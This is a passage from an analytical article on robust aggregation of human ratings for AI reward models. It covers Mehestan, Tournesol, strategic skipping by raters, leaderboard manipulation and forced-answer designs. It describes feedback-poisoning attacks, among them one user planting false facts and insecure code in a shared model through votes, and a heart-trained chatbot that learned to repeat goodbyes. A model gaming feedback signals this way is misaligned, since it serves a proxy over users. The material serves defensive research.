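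If ratings range from 0 to 5, any rule whose scores stay in that range meets this condition with *L* = 5, so the guarantee is useful only if *L* is much smaller. Allouah and colleagues prove that neither the average nor the median has a finite *L* when ratings can be any size.

A rule that ignores every ballot is perfectly resilient, so resilience is paired with a second requirement, sparse unanimity. It concerns raters who all agree but use the scale differently and skip different responses. Suppose the true scores of four responses are −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half the raters skip the fourth response and report −3, −2 and 0, which is the true score minus 1. The other half skip the first and report 0, 4 and 6, which is twice the true score plus 2. A sparsely unanimous rule recovers the true scores, up to a change of scale, if every response has enough ratings and any two raters have at least two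 responses in common to which each rater gives different scores.

### Why rescaling each ballot separately fails

Stretching each ballot so that the rater's lowest score becomes 0 and her highest becomes 1 adjusts for different scales, but it makes the result depend on which responses she skipped. If a supporter of B rates B 5, A 3 and C 0, A gets 0.6 after stretching. If she leaves C blank, A becomes the lowest response on her ballot and gets 0. Skipping C therefore hurts A as much as giving A a false zero would, even if she skipped C only because she ran out of time.

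Allouah and colleagues prove that no method can be sparsely unanimous if it normalises each ballot by itself, in any reasonable way, and then applies an average, a median or a similar rule to each response. In their proof, responses are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each is worth its own number. Everyone rates responses 1 and 2 and one other. Stretching gives that third response a 1, whether it is number 3 or number 100. Every response from 3 upwards therefore looks equally good, and as the number of responses grows, the correlation between the results and the true scores falls to zero. A workable method has to compare raters with one another, which gives a dishonest rater a chance to distort other people's scales.

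### The regularised median

The simplest rule that Allouah and colleagues use to cap influence is the quadratically regularised median. The score of a response is the value of *z* that minimises

$$\frac{z^2}{2L}+\sum_i |z-\theta_i|,$$

where the sum covers only the people who rated it. The second term alone would give the ordinary median. The first holds the score near a default of 0.

The rule acts as if the score *z* were attached to a spring fixed at 0. Each rater pulls the score towards their rating with a force of 1, however far away the rating is, and the spring pulls back with a force of *z*/*L*. Adding or removing a rater changes the raters' total pull by at most 1, so the score moves by at most *L*. If *L* is 0.1 and everyone gives a response 5, the score is 0.1 with one rater, 3 with thirty, and 5 with fifty.

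Bonnet-Weill and colleagues describe two drawbacks of this resilience. The rule is no longer exact, since it returns 3 when thirty people all give a 5. Adding a constant to every rating also doesn't add the same constant to the result. They interpret the rule in Bayesian terms, with the first term as a Gaussian prior centred on the default, which can be a value other than 0 in their version.

The choice of *L* and the default can reverse the effect of a blank. The table applies the rule to the earlier example, in which fifteen people rate A, B and C from 0 to 5 and C's six supporters leave A and B blank. Sole winners are in bold.

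| Setting | Honest ratings | B's four skip A | B's four rate A 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0.1, default 0 | A 0.9, B 0.9, C 0 | A 0.5, **B 0.9**, C 0 | A 0.1, **B 0.9**, C 0 |
| *L* = 1, default 0 | A 3, B 3, C 0 | **A 5**, B 3, C 0 | A 1, **B 3**, C 0 |
| *L* = 0.1, default 2.5 | A 3, B 3, C 2.2 | A 3, B 3, C 2.2 | A 2.6, **B 3**, C 2.2 |

In the first row, all nine ratings of A are far above its score, so each adds 0.1 and the score depends only on how many people rate A. A B supporter who honestly gives A a 3 therefore helps it as much as someone who gives it a 5, and if she skips it, B wins. With a plain median, skipping A could not have hurt it. In the second row, each rating can move the score far enough for it to reach the ratings. The four 3s then keep A's score down, and removing them raises it to 5. Falsely rating A zero helps B in all three rows.

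### Mehestan

The full algorithm, Mehestan, puts raters on a common scale before combining their scores. This requires a summary that resists outliers but becomes exact once enough people take part. The regularised median does not become exact, so Allouah and colleagues use a clipped mean. They compute a regularised median with *L*/4 in place of *L*, then clip every rating to within *nL*/4 of it, where *n* is the number of raters, and average the results.

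With *L* = 0.1 and forty ratings of 5, the interval runs from 0 to 2 and the result is 2. With a hundred such ratings, it runs from 0 to 5 and the result is 5. For ratings between −5 and 5, four hundred raters are enough to guarantee the exact average. Removing one person shifts the centre by at most *L*/4, narrows the interval by *L*/4 on each side and moves the average inside the interval by at most *L*/2, so the result changes by at most *L*.

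Mehestan then has four steps:

1. **Stretch each ballot** so that it runs from 0 to 1.
2. **Find a scaling factor for each rater.** For every other rater who scored some of the same pairs of responses, divide that person's gap between the two responses by hers, and average over the pairs. Combine these ratios across raters with the clipped mean.
3. **Find a shift for each rater** in the same way, from the differences between other people's rescaled scores and hers on responses they both rated.
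4. **Apply both corrections**, and take the regularised median of the corrected scores for each response.

In the example with four responses, the first step turns the two kinds of ballot into (0, 1/3, 1, blank) and (blank, 0, 2/3, 1). Both groups put the second and third responses 2/3 apart, so nobody needs rescaling. The first group scores both of these responses 1/3 higher than the second group, so with enough raters the third step moves the first group down by 1/6 and the second group up by 1/6. The two groups now agree, and the four responses get −1/6, 1/6, 5/6 and 7/6. The gaps are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 1, as in the true scores.

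A rater can influence a score by changing other people's scales, by changing their shifts, or through her own rating. To keep her total influence within *L*, the last three steps use *L*/7 instead of *L*. Her influence is then at most *L*/7 through the scales, 5*L*/7 through the shifts and *L*/7 through the final median.

Allouah and colleagues prove that Mehestan is *L*-Lipschitz resilient, and that it is sparsely unanimous if every response has more than

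$$N_0=\frac{8}{L}\left(\frac{\text{largest gap between true scores}}{\text{smallest nonzero gap}}\right)^2$$

ratings. In the four-response example the ratio is 4, so with *L* = 0.1 the guarantee starts at 1,280 ratings per response. Few developers could collect that many. Halving *L* doubles the number, and it is an open question whether a better algorithm could avoid this trade-off. The researchers also conjecture that no Lipschitz-resilient rule can always recover the opinion of a mere majority of active raters.

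#### Experiments

The experiments simulated 150 raters scoring 300 responses. Each honest rater gave the same true scores, adjusted by a random scale and shift. To make the missing ratings uneven, the researchers removed scores for the best fifth of the responses from half the raters and scores for the worst fifth from the other half. They measured the correlation between each method's output and the true scores, averaged over 20 runs.

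The plain median failed to recover the true scores. Stretching each ballot and then taking the median did better than Mehestan when ratings were scarcest, because too few raters had rated the same responses. With more ratings, Mehestan recovered the true scores well and the simpler method did not. Setting *L* to 0.1 instead of infinity reduced accuracy only slightly.

In a second experiment, each honest rater scored about 8% of the responses, which gave roughly twelve ratings per response, while malicious raters all submitted the same random scores for every response. Mehestan did badly without a cap and held up better with *L* = 0.1. This is encouraging because twelve ratings are far below the number the theorem requires. But the attackers scored every response and weren't trying to promote a particular one, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the cap limits raters who strategically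 skip a few responses.

### What the cap means for a blank

Under Lipschitz resilience, removing a rater's full ballot moves each score by at most *L*, and adding her partial ballot in its place moves it by at most *L* again. Leaving blanks can therefore change any score by at most 2*L*, and the lead of one response over another by at most 4*L*. The same limits apply to false ratings. For a regularised median without rescaling, a blank only removes one rating from one response, so leaving blanks changes any score by at most *L*.

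The cap limits the size of the effect but doesn't stop it from changing the winner. In the first row of the table, a single B supporter who skips A turns a tie at 0.9 into a loss for A, with scores of 0.8 for A and 0.9 for B. If *L* were 0.01, A would still lose, with scores of 0.08 and 0.09. When ratings are scarce, reducing *L* shrinks the margins between responses along with the rater's influence.

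A small *L* is more useful if the developer cares about the size of the scores. Suppose the developer uses them as rewards and the trained model produces responses in proportion to $e^{\beta r}$, as in the earlier calculation. One rater's blanks can then multiply the odds between two responses by at most $e^{4\beta L}$. With β = 10, that factor is about 55 for *L* = 0.1 but only 1.5 for *L* = 0.01. A cap also helps when the developer acts only on scores that cross a fixed threshold.

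The caps add up across a group. Ten raters who coordinate can change their ballots to move a score by up to 20*L*, and someone who adds a thousand fake accounts can move it by up to 1,000*L*. Allouah and colleagues do not claim that honesty is a rater's best strategy under Mehestan, and leave that question for later work.

The main drawback of the regularised median is that it gives low scores to good responses that few people have read. With *L* = 0.1 and a default of 0, ten ratings of 5 give a regularised median of 1, while forty ratings of 2 give 2, so a mediocre response with many raters beats an excellent one with few. Raters can exploit this by not rating responses that compete with the one they favour, and ratings skipped without strategic intent do the same harm.

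### Tournesol

Tournesol is a website whose volunteers compare pairs of YouTube videos and report which they would recommend more widely. *Tournesol* (2021) describes an early version that fitted each contributor's scores and the shared scores together by minimising a single loss. Since September 2023, the site has used a system based on an adapted form of Mehestan. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) reports over 10,000 active users, 35,000 videos and 190,000 comparisons, an average of about nineteen comparisons per user and eleven appearances per video.

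The system first turns each user's comparisons into scores, using the method in *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023). This method guarantees that judging a video more favourably never lowers that user's score for it. Users choose which videos to compare, so anyone can withhold a score from a rival video by never picking it, and this looks the same as ordinary use.

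Hoang and colleagues adapted Mehestan for a site where most people contribute little. They match everyone's scale to that of the hundred most active users who have enough trust. In the final step, they replace the median with a regularised 20th percentile, so that a video most people like scores higher than one that half the users love and half hate. They also lower the default score for unrated videos. The videos people rate tend to be good, so the average rated video would be too high a default, and they instead place zero at about the 15th percentile of rated videos.

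The site sets *L* to 0.1. In the final step, one user can move a video's score from 0 to 0.1 at most, or about 10 points on the displayed scale from −100 to 100. Someone with many fake accounts could get around this limit, so the site bases voting weight on trust. Users gain trust when they confirm an email address at an institution that does not hand out addresses freely, or when trusted users vouch for them. The site also gives accounts some weight beyond the trust they have earned, but on any one video this extra weight totals at most two full votes plus a tenth of the trusted weight. If no trusted user has rated a video, untrusted accounts can together move its score by about 20 displayed points, however many there are.

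In simulations of the whole system, a larger *L* gave more accurate scores when most users were trustworthy. The live site's figures measure how much people use it, not how often they try to manipulate it.

*The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) brings the idea closer to a reward model by combining ratings and comparisons in one model, which can also score items by their features. The paper proves a bound on the effect of adding or removing a single answer, which applies directly to skipped questions. Without features, and with answers from −1 to 1, the bound is four times the variance of the prior, the model's initial assumption about how widely scores vary. Keeping each answer's effect below 0.1 would require a variance of 0.025, which pulls all scores strongly towards zero.

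This bound applies to each answer, so if a rater skips all fifty questions she could answer, the limit on her total influence is 5 instead of 0.1. A developer who wants to cap each person's influence would also have to limit how many questions each person can answer.

### Simpler ways to limit influence

A developer may not need Mehestan if all raters use a fixed scale in roughly the same way. The alternatives below are easier to explain. The calculations again use the fifteen raters' scores from 0 to 5.

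**A minimum number of ratings** excludes a response until enough people have rated it. In an average of fifty ratings, no single rating can account for more than 0.1 of a point. But the cut-off gives raters a reason to skip. Suppose the minimum is nine. With honest ratings, A has exactly nine and wins with an average of 4.11 to B's 3.89. If one B supporter skips A, A has only eight ratings and is excluded, so B wins. Because one skipped rating can change the result this abruptly, the rule cannot have a small *L*.

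**Shrinkage towards a prior** avoids the abrupt change. The developer adds *m* imaginary ratings with a value of μ to each response, so that *n* real ratings $r_i$ give a score of

$$\frac{m\mu+\sum_i r_i}{m+n}.$$

This method adds imaginary ratings at a default value the developer chooses, just as the earlier method added zero votes. On a scale from 0 to 5, with twenty-four imaginary ratings of 2.5, adding or removing one real rating never moves a score by more than 0.1. A regularised median with *L* = 0.1 has the same cap. With imaginary ratings, however, one rater's influence keeps falling as more people take part, whereas under the regularised median a rater can still move the score by the full 0.1 when a large group is evenly split.

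The drawback is that the shrunken average never quite reaches a unanimous rating. After twenty-five ratings of 5, it is 3.78, whereas a regularised median with a default of 2.5 has reached 5. In the example, honest ratings give A 2.94 and B 2.88. If all four B supporters skip A, it stays ahead with 2.93. One false zero from a B supporter lowers A to 2.85, and B wins. So on a bounded scale, shrinkage limits the effect of skipped ratings about as well as the more elaborate rule does, and it has the same weakness to false ratings.

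**Equal total weight per rater** stops prolific raters from dominating. Hoang and colleagues use this when they estimate how widely scores vary, giving each score a weight inversely proportional to the number of videos its author compared. But using such weights to choose a winner would reward bullet votes. C's six supporters, who rate only C, would each give it a weight of 1, while the other nine raters would each give all three responses a weight of 1/3. Under a regularised median with *L* = 0.1 and a default of 0, all three responses would tie at 0.3. If one B supporter rated only B, the scores would become 0.37 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.27 for A.

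Dividing each rater's weight by the number of responses she was shown, instead of the number she rated, removes the reward for skipping. She can still withhold support from A by skipping it, but that weight is then lost instead of going to her favourite, B.

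## Evidence on whether raters skip or distort feedback strategically

There seems to be no documented case of raters leaving blanks to steer a reward model. The proofs and worked examples so far show only that they could. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can do great damage, but this is also a theoretical result.

The lack of a documented case of strategic skipping or distortion is weak evidence that raters don't do it, because the usual data would be unlikely to reveal it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, write that an outside analyst typically gets the prompt, the responses, the choice and often a timestamp. Rater IDs are unreliable, and records of what else a rater saw or how tasks reached her are usually missing. If a dataset holds only answered comparisons, it has no record of skipped ones.

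### How often people decline to choose

Most published rates are for ties, which are at least recorded. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with ties, counted them in common preference datasets. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of Chatbot Arena votes, covering text, search and image models. Meta's figure for its chatbot comes from *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) and concerns a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply.

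| Data | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Pairs to which GPT-4 gave equal scores | 17.0% |
| Chatbot Arena conversations | Ties | 29.4% |
| Three Chatbot Arena collections | Ties | roughly 30–40% |
| Meta AI | Messages with no heart | about 99.9% |

The first row provides a baseline. GPT-4 has no stake in the outcome but still scored one pair in six equally, so a high tie rate can occur without strategic rating.

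To study what ties mean, Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade 3,000 user queries for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest queries and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, presumably because both models got the answer right. The closeness of the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference to how likely a tie was, whereas *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* found that ties are more common between evenly matched models. That paper measured closeness by the votes between the particular pair rather than by overall ratings, which may explain part of the disagreement, but neither pattern looks like strategic rating.

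In Tang and colleagues' data, treating a tie as missing worked better than treating it as half a win for each side. When they stopped updating the ratings after ties, four rating systems predicted later votes better, with average relative gains of 0.5% to 3.0%, even though the test still included ties. Dropping the same number of votes at random changed almost nothing.

### Blanks that depend on the response

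Several reports on deployed chatbots describe missing ratings that depend on what the model wrote. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) found that users often skip the thumbs-up when a model asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer instead. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when the model says thank you and good night. As a result, a model trained to predict thumbs-up favoured long answers over clarifying questions. The developers chose not to optimise the chatbot directly for predicted thumbs-up and used the prediction as one extra score for choosing among candidate responses.

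Meta trained a reward model on such a signal. Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if a user gave it a heart and 0 otherwise, so a blank counted as the lowest grade. They raised the share of hearts in the training data to 10% and trained the model on a million examples. Users seldom give a heart even to a valid refusal, so the model sometimes penalised such refusals. Filtering the data barely helped, and they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

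This is the clearest evidence that blanks can distort a real reward model, even when nobody intends it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) illustrates the general point with copying, another signal that developers can log. People copy good factual answers into documents but rarely copy friendly conversation, even when they like it, so the absence of copying is weak evidence that they disliked a conversational response.

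*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) adjusts for some topics attracting more feedback than others. It groups interactions by topic, estimates satisfaction within each topic, and weights each estimate by how often the topic occurs rather than by how much feedback it attracts. Suppose 80% of conversations are about coding and 20% are casual chat, but 60% of the feedback comes from chat. If 50% of the coding feedback and 90% of the chat feedback is positive, the raw figure is 74% positive and the reweighted figure is 58%.

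The correction assumes that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to give feedback. If 60% of coding users are satisfied but the dissatisfied ones are twice as likely to give feedback, only 43% of the coding feedback will be positive, and reweighting topics can't fix that. A strategic rater deliberately violates the assumption, since she decides whether to give feedback based on the response she is rating.

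### Raters who contradict themselves

Research on paid raters has found many unreliable answers, but this is a different problem from strategic distortion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined PRISM, in which people score chatbots' replies, and PluriHarms, in which they score how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. One PRISM rater saw the same exchange of greetings three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Of 44 cases in which a rater scored identical content at least 15 points apart, the researchers judged that 25 reflected no real opinion, though they acknowledge that this classification required interpretation.

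They then measured each PluriHarms rater's consistency by comparing the spread of her scores within one type of harm with the spread in random groups of her scores. More permissive raters were less consistent. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and across raters the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

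To test whether inconsistent raters affect labels, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped the majority label for 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped it for 11. In their main text, they report that removing inconsistent raters affected 18.6% of prompts. They didn't test random halves, so some of the flips may come from using a smaller pool.

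These flips show that labels depend on who answers, but they are not evidence of strategy. A rater who wanted permissive labels would score every borderline prompt low, and would gain nothing by scoring the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another. The finding still matters for skipped ratings, because if strict raters skip more often than permissive ones, for whatever reason, the labels will become more permissive.

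How much this affects a trained model is less clear. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same 10,461 comparisons between six models. The two groups often disagreed about individual comparisons but ranked the models identically. Six models are easy to rank with that many votes, and the paper warns that small leaderboards hide disagreement. A reward model learns from the individual comparisons, so differences between raters can affect it more than they affect a ranking of six models.

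These studies suggest that hired raters skip or distort feedback out of carelessness or because they have no opinion. Developers can also make strategic rating harder by withholding information from raters. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, for example, annotators saw neither the models' names nor the training methods, so they couldn't easily have favoured a particular model or method.

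### People who adapt their feedback to an algorithm

The best evidence that people withhold feedback on purpose comes from recommendation systems. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and randomly assigned 750 participants to different instructions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half heard only that the system was learning about people's musical tastes. Separately, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm learned mainly from likes and dislikes, told others it learned from listening time, and gave the rest no explanation.

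Participants who believed that likes and dislikes mattered to the algorithm gave an average of 11.7 of them, while those who believed that listening time mattered gave 6.4. Both groups used the same music player, so they were responding to their beliefs about the algorithm. In a survey afterwards, nearly half reported behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignore content they like so that the platform won't show them too much of it. This is strategic omission, but it is self-reported and meant to shape their own feeds.

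The same experiment suggests that a stake in the outcome makes people give more feedback. Participants who expected recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't. But a music service uses a listener's feedback mostly for her own benefit, so the algorithm's objective roughly matches hers. The fifteen raters, by contrast, share one result, and A's and B's supporters each lose something by being fully informative.

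*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a simplified model of a recommender in which everyone's ratings together shape what each user sees. When everyone rates honestly, users with common tastes get their favourite items, while users with rare tastes get popular items they don't like. Users with rare tastes therefore have a reason to depart from honest ratings. This result is theoretical, so it doesn't show how many people do so, or whether they would bother with a chatbot, where each person's reaction is one among millions.

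### Votes that move public rankings

Public leaderboards rank models by visitors' votes, and a high rank is worth money to a developer, so developers have a much stronger motive to manipulate the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tested how far manipulation could move 55 models in the ranking, using about 100,000 stored votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). LMArena fits a Bradley–Terry model, as reward learning does. The researchers added up to 10,000 votes, or up to ten copies of an existing model, and recomputed the ranking.

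| Manipulation | Who would do it | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest votes, chosen by recomputing the ranking each time | Voters | 20 places |
| Dishonest votes, chosen by a simple rule | Voters | 15 places |
| Honest votes on prompts that suit one model | Voters | 15 places |
| Entering copies of a model that hurts rivals | Developers | 15 places |
| Entering copies and choosing prompts | Both | 45 places |

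The largest rises are unusual. The combined method moved one model 45 places, but it moved only nine models by more than ten places, while the first kind of dishonest voting moved 23 models that far. Rises of two or three places required less than 2% of the votes.

Dishonest votes worked even when many of them were on pairs that didn't include the favoured model. B's supporters exploit this weakness when they misreport their preference between A and C. Fleisig and colleagues also name abstention as a tactic, in which a voter skips pairs without her favourite even though she has a preference. The experiment showed the effect of false votes, but it did not measure abstention by itself, so the effect of skipping remains theoretical.

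For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test any of this on the live site. Their voting results also assume that voters can identify the anonymous models they are judging. Their tests suggest this is often possible for open models and harder for proprietary ones. The number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the leaderboard's total votes. LMArena's main text ranking has over five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. A volunteer with a favourite company could not cast that many, but an organised campaign might.

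#### Developers who choose what to enter

A developer can change a ranking by entering more models, even if every vote is honest. If model C usually loses to A but beats B, adding copies of C gives A more wins and B more losses. Fleisig and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in the real data. Including or excluding one company's family of models moved some of the others by one to four places. Removing the same number of votes at random explained only part of this movement. These results don't show that any company entered models to change the ranking.

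*The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper about LMArena, argues that private testing before release, uneven sampling of models and the quiet removal of some models gave certain companies an advantage. The extent of the problem is disputed. These criticisms concern developers and the site's own procedures, not how honestly visitors vote.

Changing the aggregation rule helped a little. Fleisig and colleagues gave more weight to wins by models with strong records. Their rule adapts the variant of Borda used in Nauru's parliamentary elections, where first place earns 1 point, second place ½ and third place ⅓. With their preferred setting, the largest rise in rank from entering copies fell from 15 places to 8, but the average model's best rise went up slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81. Political scientists cited in the paper found that strategic voting and nomination were effective in Kiribati under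 ordinary Borda, but seemed much less effective in Nauru.

The leaderboard results apply best to reward models trained directly on strangers' votes. They apply poorly to hired raters, who can't choose their prompts or submit models and usually have no reason to care which model wins.

### User feedback that changes a trained model

Meta's experiment shows how much a model can change when a developer optimises it for users' ordinary reactions. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts, then tested each on at least a million prompts from real users. A weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. Since the starting rate was about 0.1%, the larger increase was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

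The change was easier to see in the model's behaviour than in those numbers. Users had often given hearts to friendly farewells, and with the higher weight the share of messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. The model sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who wasn't leaving. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a similar bias against clarifying questions, so the pattern is probably not specific to one emoji.

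All of this data came from people reacting as they pleased. A user could do little to steer this system by omission, because they can only withhold hearts they would otherwise have given, and users give hearts to only about one in a thousand messages. Giving false reactions is a more promising tactic.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested that tactic. It showed that one user with no special access, using only prompts and up or down votes, could cause lasting changes in a model that everyone else would receive. The changes included invented facts, less secure computer code and false financial news. This is strong evidence that training can be vulnerable to distorted feedback, but the researchers staged the attack. How much one user could change a commercial model depends on how much other feedback the developer mixes in and what checks it applies.

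Real logs contain feedback that a developer would not want to learn from. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user responded positively after getting a model to bypass its safety training. The log can't show whether the user was trying to encourage the behaviour or was just pleased.

### Telling a strategic blank from an innocent one

To study blanks, a developer has to record the comparisons that raters saw and did not answer, along with who saw them, in what order and for how long. A blank after two seconds on a long response probably means that the rater didn't read it, while one after two minutes is more ambiguous.

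Such records can help show whether raters skip strategically. Each of B's four supporters sees three comparisons, and the only one that helps B's rival is A against C. If each of them skipped one comparison at random, the chance that all four would skip that one is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81. The order of the comparisons has to be random, because if the interface always showed A against C last, tired raters would produce the same pattern. Even with a random order, the skips may not be strategic, since someone who cares only about B may find the comparison between A and C boring.

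A developer could also ask raters to fill in a random sample of the ratings they skipped, promising not to train on the answers. Marlin and colleagues did something similar when they had LaunchCast users rate random songs. If raters skip strategically, the answers they withheld should favour the main rival of their favourite more often than chance would explain.

Testing whether withheld answers favour one side takes many of them. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule of thumb that about $2.63/\delta^2$ answers are needed for a 90% chance of detecting, at the 5% significance level, that a true share differs from 50%, where δ is the distance from one half. If one blank in ten is strategic and always hides an answer favouring the rival, while the rest split evenly, then 55% of the withheld answers favour the rival, and the developer needs about 1,050 of them to detect the imbalance.

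Even a clear result would show only that blanks depend on opinions, as they did for LaunchCast users who had no rival to defeat. To isolate the strategic motive, a developer would have to change the effect of a blank, as Cen and colleagues changed what listeners believed about the algorithm. The developer could tell half of the raters that a blank counts as 0 and the other half that blanks are left out of the average. As in the earlier example, skipping A hurts it under the first rule and helps it under the second, so strategic B supporters should skip A more often under the first. Raters with no such motive should skip A equally often under both rules, or less often under the first if they worry about penalising a response they never reached.

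Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise the possibility that stressful working conditions shift many raters' judgments in the same direction at once. In ordinary data, this could look like a coordinated campaign. Random assignment would also deal with this problem, because the stress would affect both halves of the experiment equally. The main limitation is that explaining the rule may give raters the idea of skipping strategically. The experiment would measure how many people are willing to do so once they understand the rule, which is probably more than the number who do so now.

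## Compulsory answers, skip options and payments

A developer who can't tell strategic blanks from innocent ones can try to prevent them while collecting the feedback. Without altering the aggregation rule, she can change which answers raters may give, which questions they see and what they earn.

### Four answer formats

Kruger and Terzopoulou note that nobody can omit a preference if everyone must submit complete preferences. The table compares that design with three looser ones.

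| Design | Omission | Addition | Flipping | Information lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every comparison compulsory | Impossible | Unavoidable for raters with no view | Possible | Which answers reflect a real preference |
| Tie option | Possible, through a false tie | Possible | Possible | Whether a rater found the responses equal or had no view |
| "Cannot judge" option | Possible, through a false excuse | Possible | Possible | The opinions of raters who could have judged |
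| Free choice of what to rate | Possible, by doing nothing | Possible | Possible | Whether the rater ever considered the response |

On a compulsory scale with no midpoint, like the eight-point scale mentioned earlier, the six C supporters would have to invent a preference between A and B. If each tosses a coin, there is a 34% chance that B beats A once their answers are added to the other nine. Every pair then has fifteen answers, so the fitted reward model follows the Borda count and puts B first. If all six click whichever response appears first, and the interface always shows B first, B beats A by 10 to 5. Shuffling the order of the responses would remove this bias, but the six answers would still be random.

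Requiring answers gains the developer little in return, because B's supporters can still answer the question about A and C falsely. If the C supporters' invented answers split evenly, two such false answers put B ahead, and a positional scoring rule can't prevent this without ignoring full rankings altogether. Compulsory answers stop only the raters who would skip a question but wouldn't lie, and nobody seems to have measured how many there are.

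A tie option, like the one on Command A's five-point scale, lets C's supporters answer without inventing a preference. It also lets B's supporters give a milder false answer. If a tie counts as half a win for each side, three of B's supporters can put B ahead by reporting that A and C are equally good.

A separate "cannot judge" button distinguishes a rater who finds two answers equal from one who doesn't understand them. According to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, contractors who rated answers from Google's Gemini model could at one time skip prompts far outside their expertise. In December 2024, Google reportedly told the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic that contractors could no longer do this and should instead rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked the relevant knowledge. One contractor objected that skipping was meant to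 pass the question to someone better qualified. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, and that the ratings don't directly affect its algorithms, so they may not have been used to train a reward model. The note is still a sensible compromise, since it gives a reason to discount the rating while keeping it on record.

The contractor was right about skips that come from ignorance, but passing a question to new raters works less well when the skip was strategic. Suppose B's supporters claim they cannot judge A against C, and the developer gives the question to new raters from the same population. If B's supporters among the new raters also skip it, the developer will fill the gap in her data but keep the bias, because about 5 in 11 of the answers will favour A, although 9 in 15 of the population do.

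Letting raters choose what to rate loses the most information, because a response that a rater ignored looks the same in the data as one she never saw. But it is cheap to run, and people tend to choose subjects they know. On a public site such as Tournesol, requiring volunteers to judge particular videos might drive them away.

### Laws against single-shot voting

American election law shows which voters can be harmed by being required to use all their votes. In an at-large election for several seats, each voter usually has as many votes as there are seats. A voter who uses only one casts a single-shot vote, also called a bullet vote.

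Suppose 100 voters fill three seats from six candidates. Forty voters belong to a minority and vote only for X. The other sixty spread their 180 votes evenly over X's five rivals, who get 36 each, so X wins a seat with 40. If the law requires the forty to use all three votes, they must give 80 votes to X's rivals. If they spread these evenly, each rival rises to 52 and X comes last.

In 1955, North Carolina passed a law requiring voters to choose as many candidates as there were seats. If a voter chose fewer, officials did not count her vote for that office. The law never covered the whole state, and the legislature added and removed places over the years. *An Act to Amend G. S. 163-175* (1959) imposed a similar requirement on one city, Washington in Beaufort County.

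In the *Interview with G.K. Butterfield*, recorded in 1993 and published by Who Built America?, Butterfield describes how his father won and lost a seat on the town board of Wilson, North Carolina. His father was elected in 1953, the first Black candidate to win public office in the eastern part of the state, and won again in 1955. In 1957, the board replaced its wards with at-large elections and banned single-shot votes. His father lost that year, and Wilson had no Black board member until the mid-1970s. The change to at-large elections was probably responsible for much of this, even without the ban. Butterfield estimates that Black voters made up 45 or 50% of his father's ward but only 15 or 20% of the town's registered voters. The ban removed a way for them to compensate for their smaller share.

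Courts disagreed about these laws. In *Boineau v. Thornton* (1964), a federal court upheld South Carolina's version. Voters in Richland County had to choose ten people for the state's House of Representatives, and the voting machines stayed locked until they did. The Republicans had nominated only two candidates, and the judges accepted that the rule put those two at some disadvantage. But they thought single-shot votes would dilute the votes of people who filled in a whole slate. They also expected other groups to retaliate, as in the Burr dilemma, until someone won a seat with a handful of votes. Finally, they objected that a right to vote for fewer candidates "would be a boon to minorities".

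Eight years later, in *Dunston v. Scott* (1972), another federal court struck down North Carolina's law. Black voters had argued that the legislature meant to weaken their votes. The judges did not decide that question, but ruled that the state had given no reason for applying the law in some places and not others. They also doubted that a state could require people to vote for a candidate of another race or political philosophy to have their votes counted.

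Among the fifteen raters, C's supporters are like those minority voters, since they like one option and have no view on the rest. How much compulsory answers hurt them depends on the aggregation rule. If the developer counts wins, as pessimistic Borda does, their forced answers about A and B add six wins to C's rivals, and A's lead over C grows from two points to five if those answers split evenly. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the same answers hardly change C's standing. With C fixed at 0, A moves from 0.47 to 0.45 and B from 0.34 to 0.36.

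### Random assignment and hidden alternatives

A developer can assign comparisons to raters at random instead of forcing them to answer. The comparisons a rater never saw are then missing completely at random, and any other blank is one she chose to leave. Random assignment also prevents her from spending all her time on the comparisons that most help her favourite.

However, it doesn't reduce the share of answers that a camp can withhold. Suppose each of the fifteen raters sees one of the three comparisons. Honest answers to the comparison of A and C split 3 to 2 for A on average. If B's supporters skip that comparison when they get it, the average becomes 1.67 to 2, the same ratio as the 5 to 6 when every rater sees all three comparisons.

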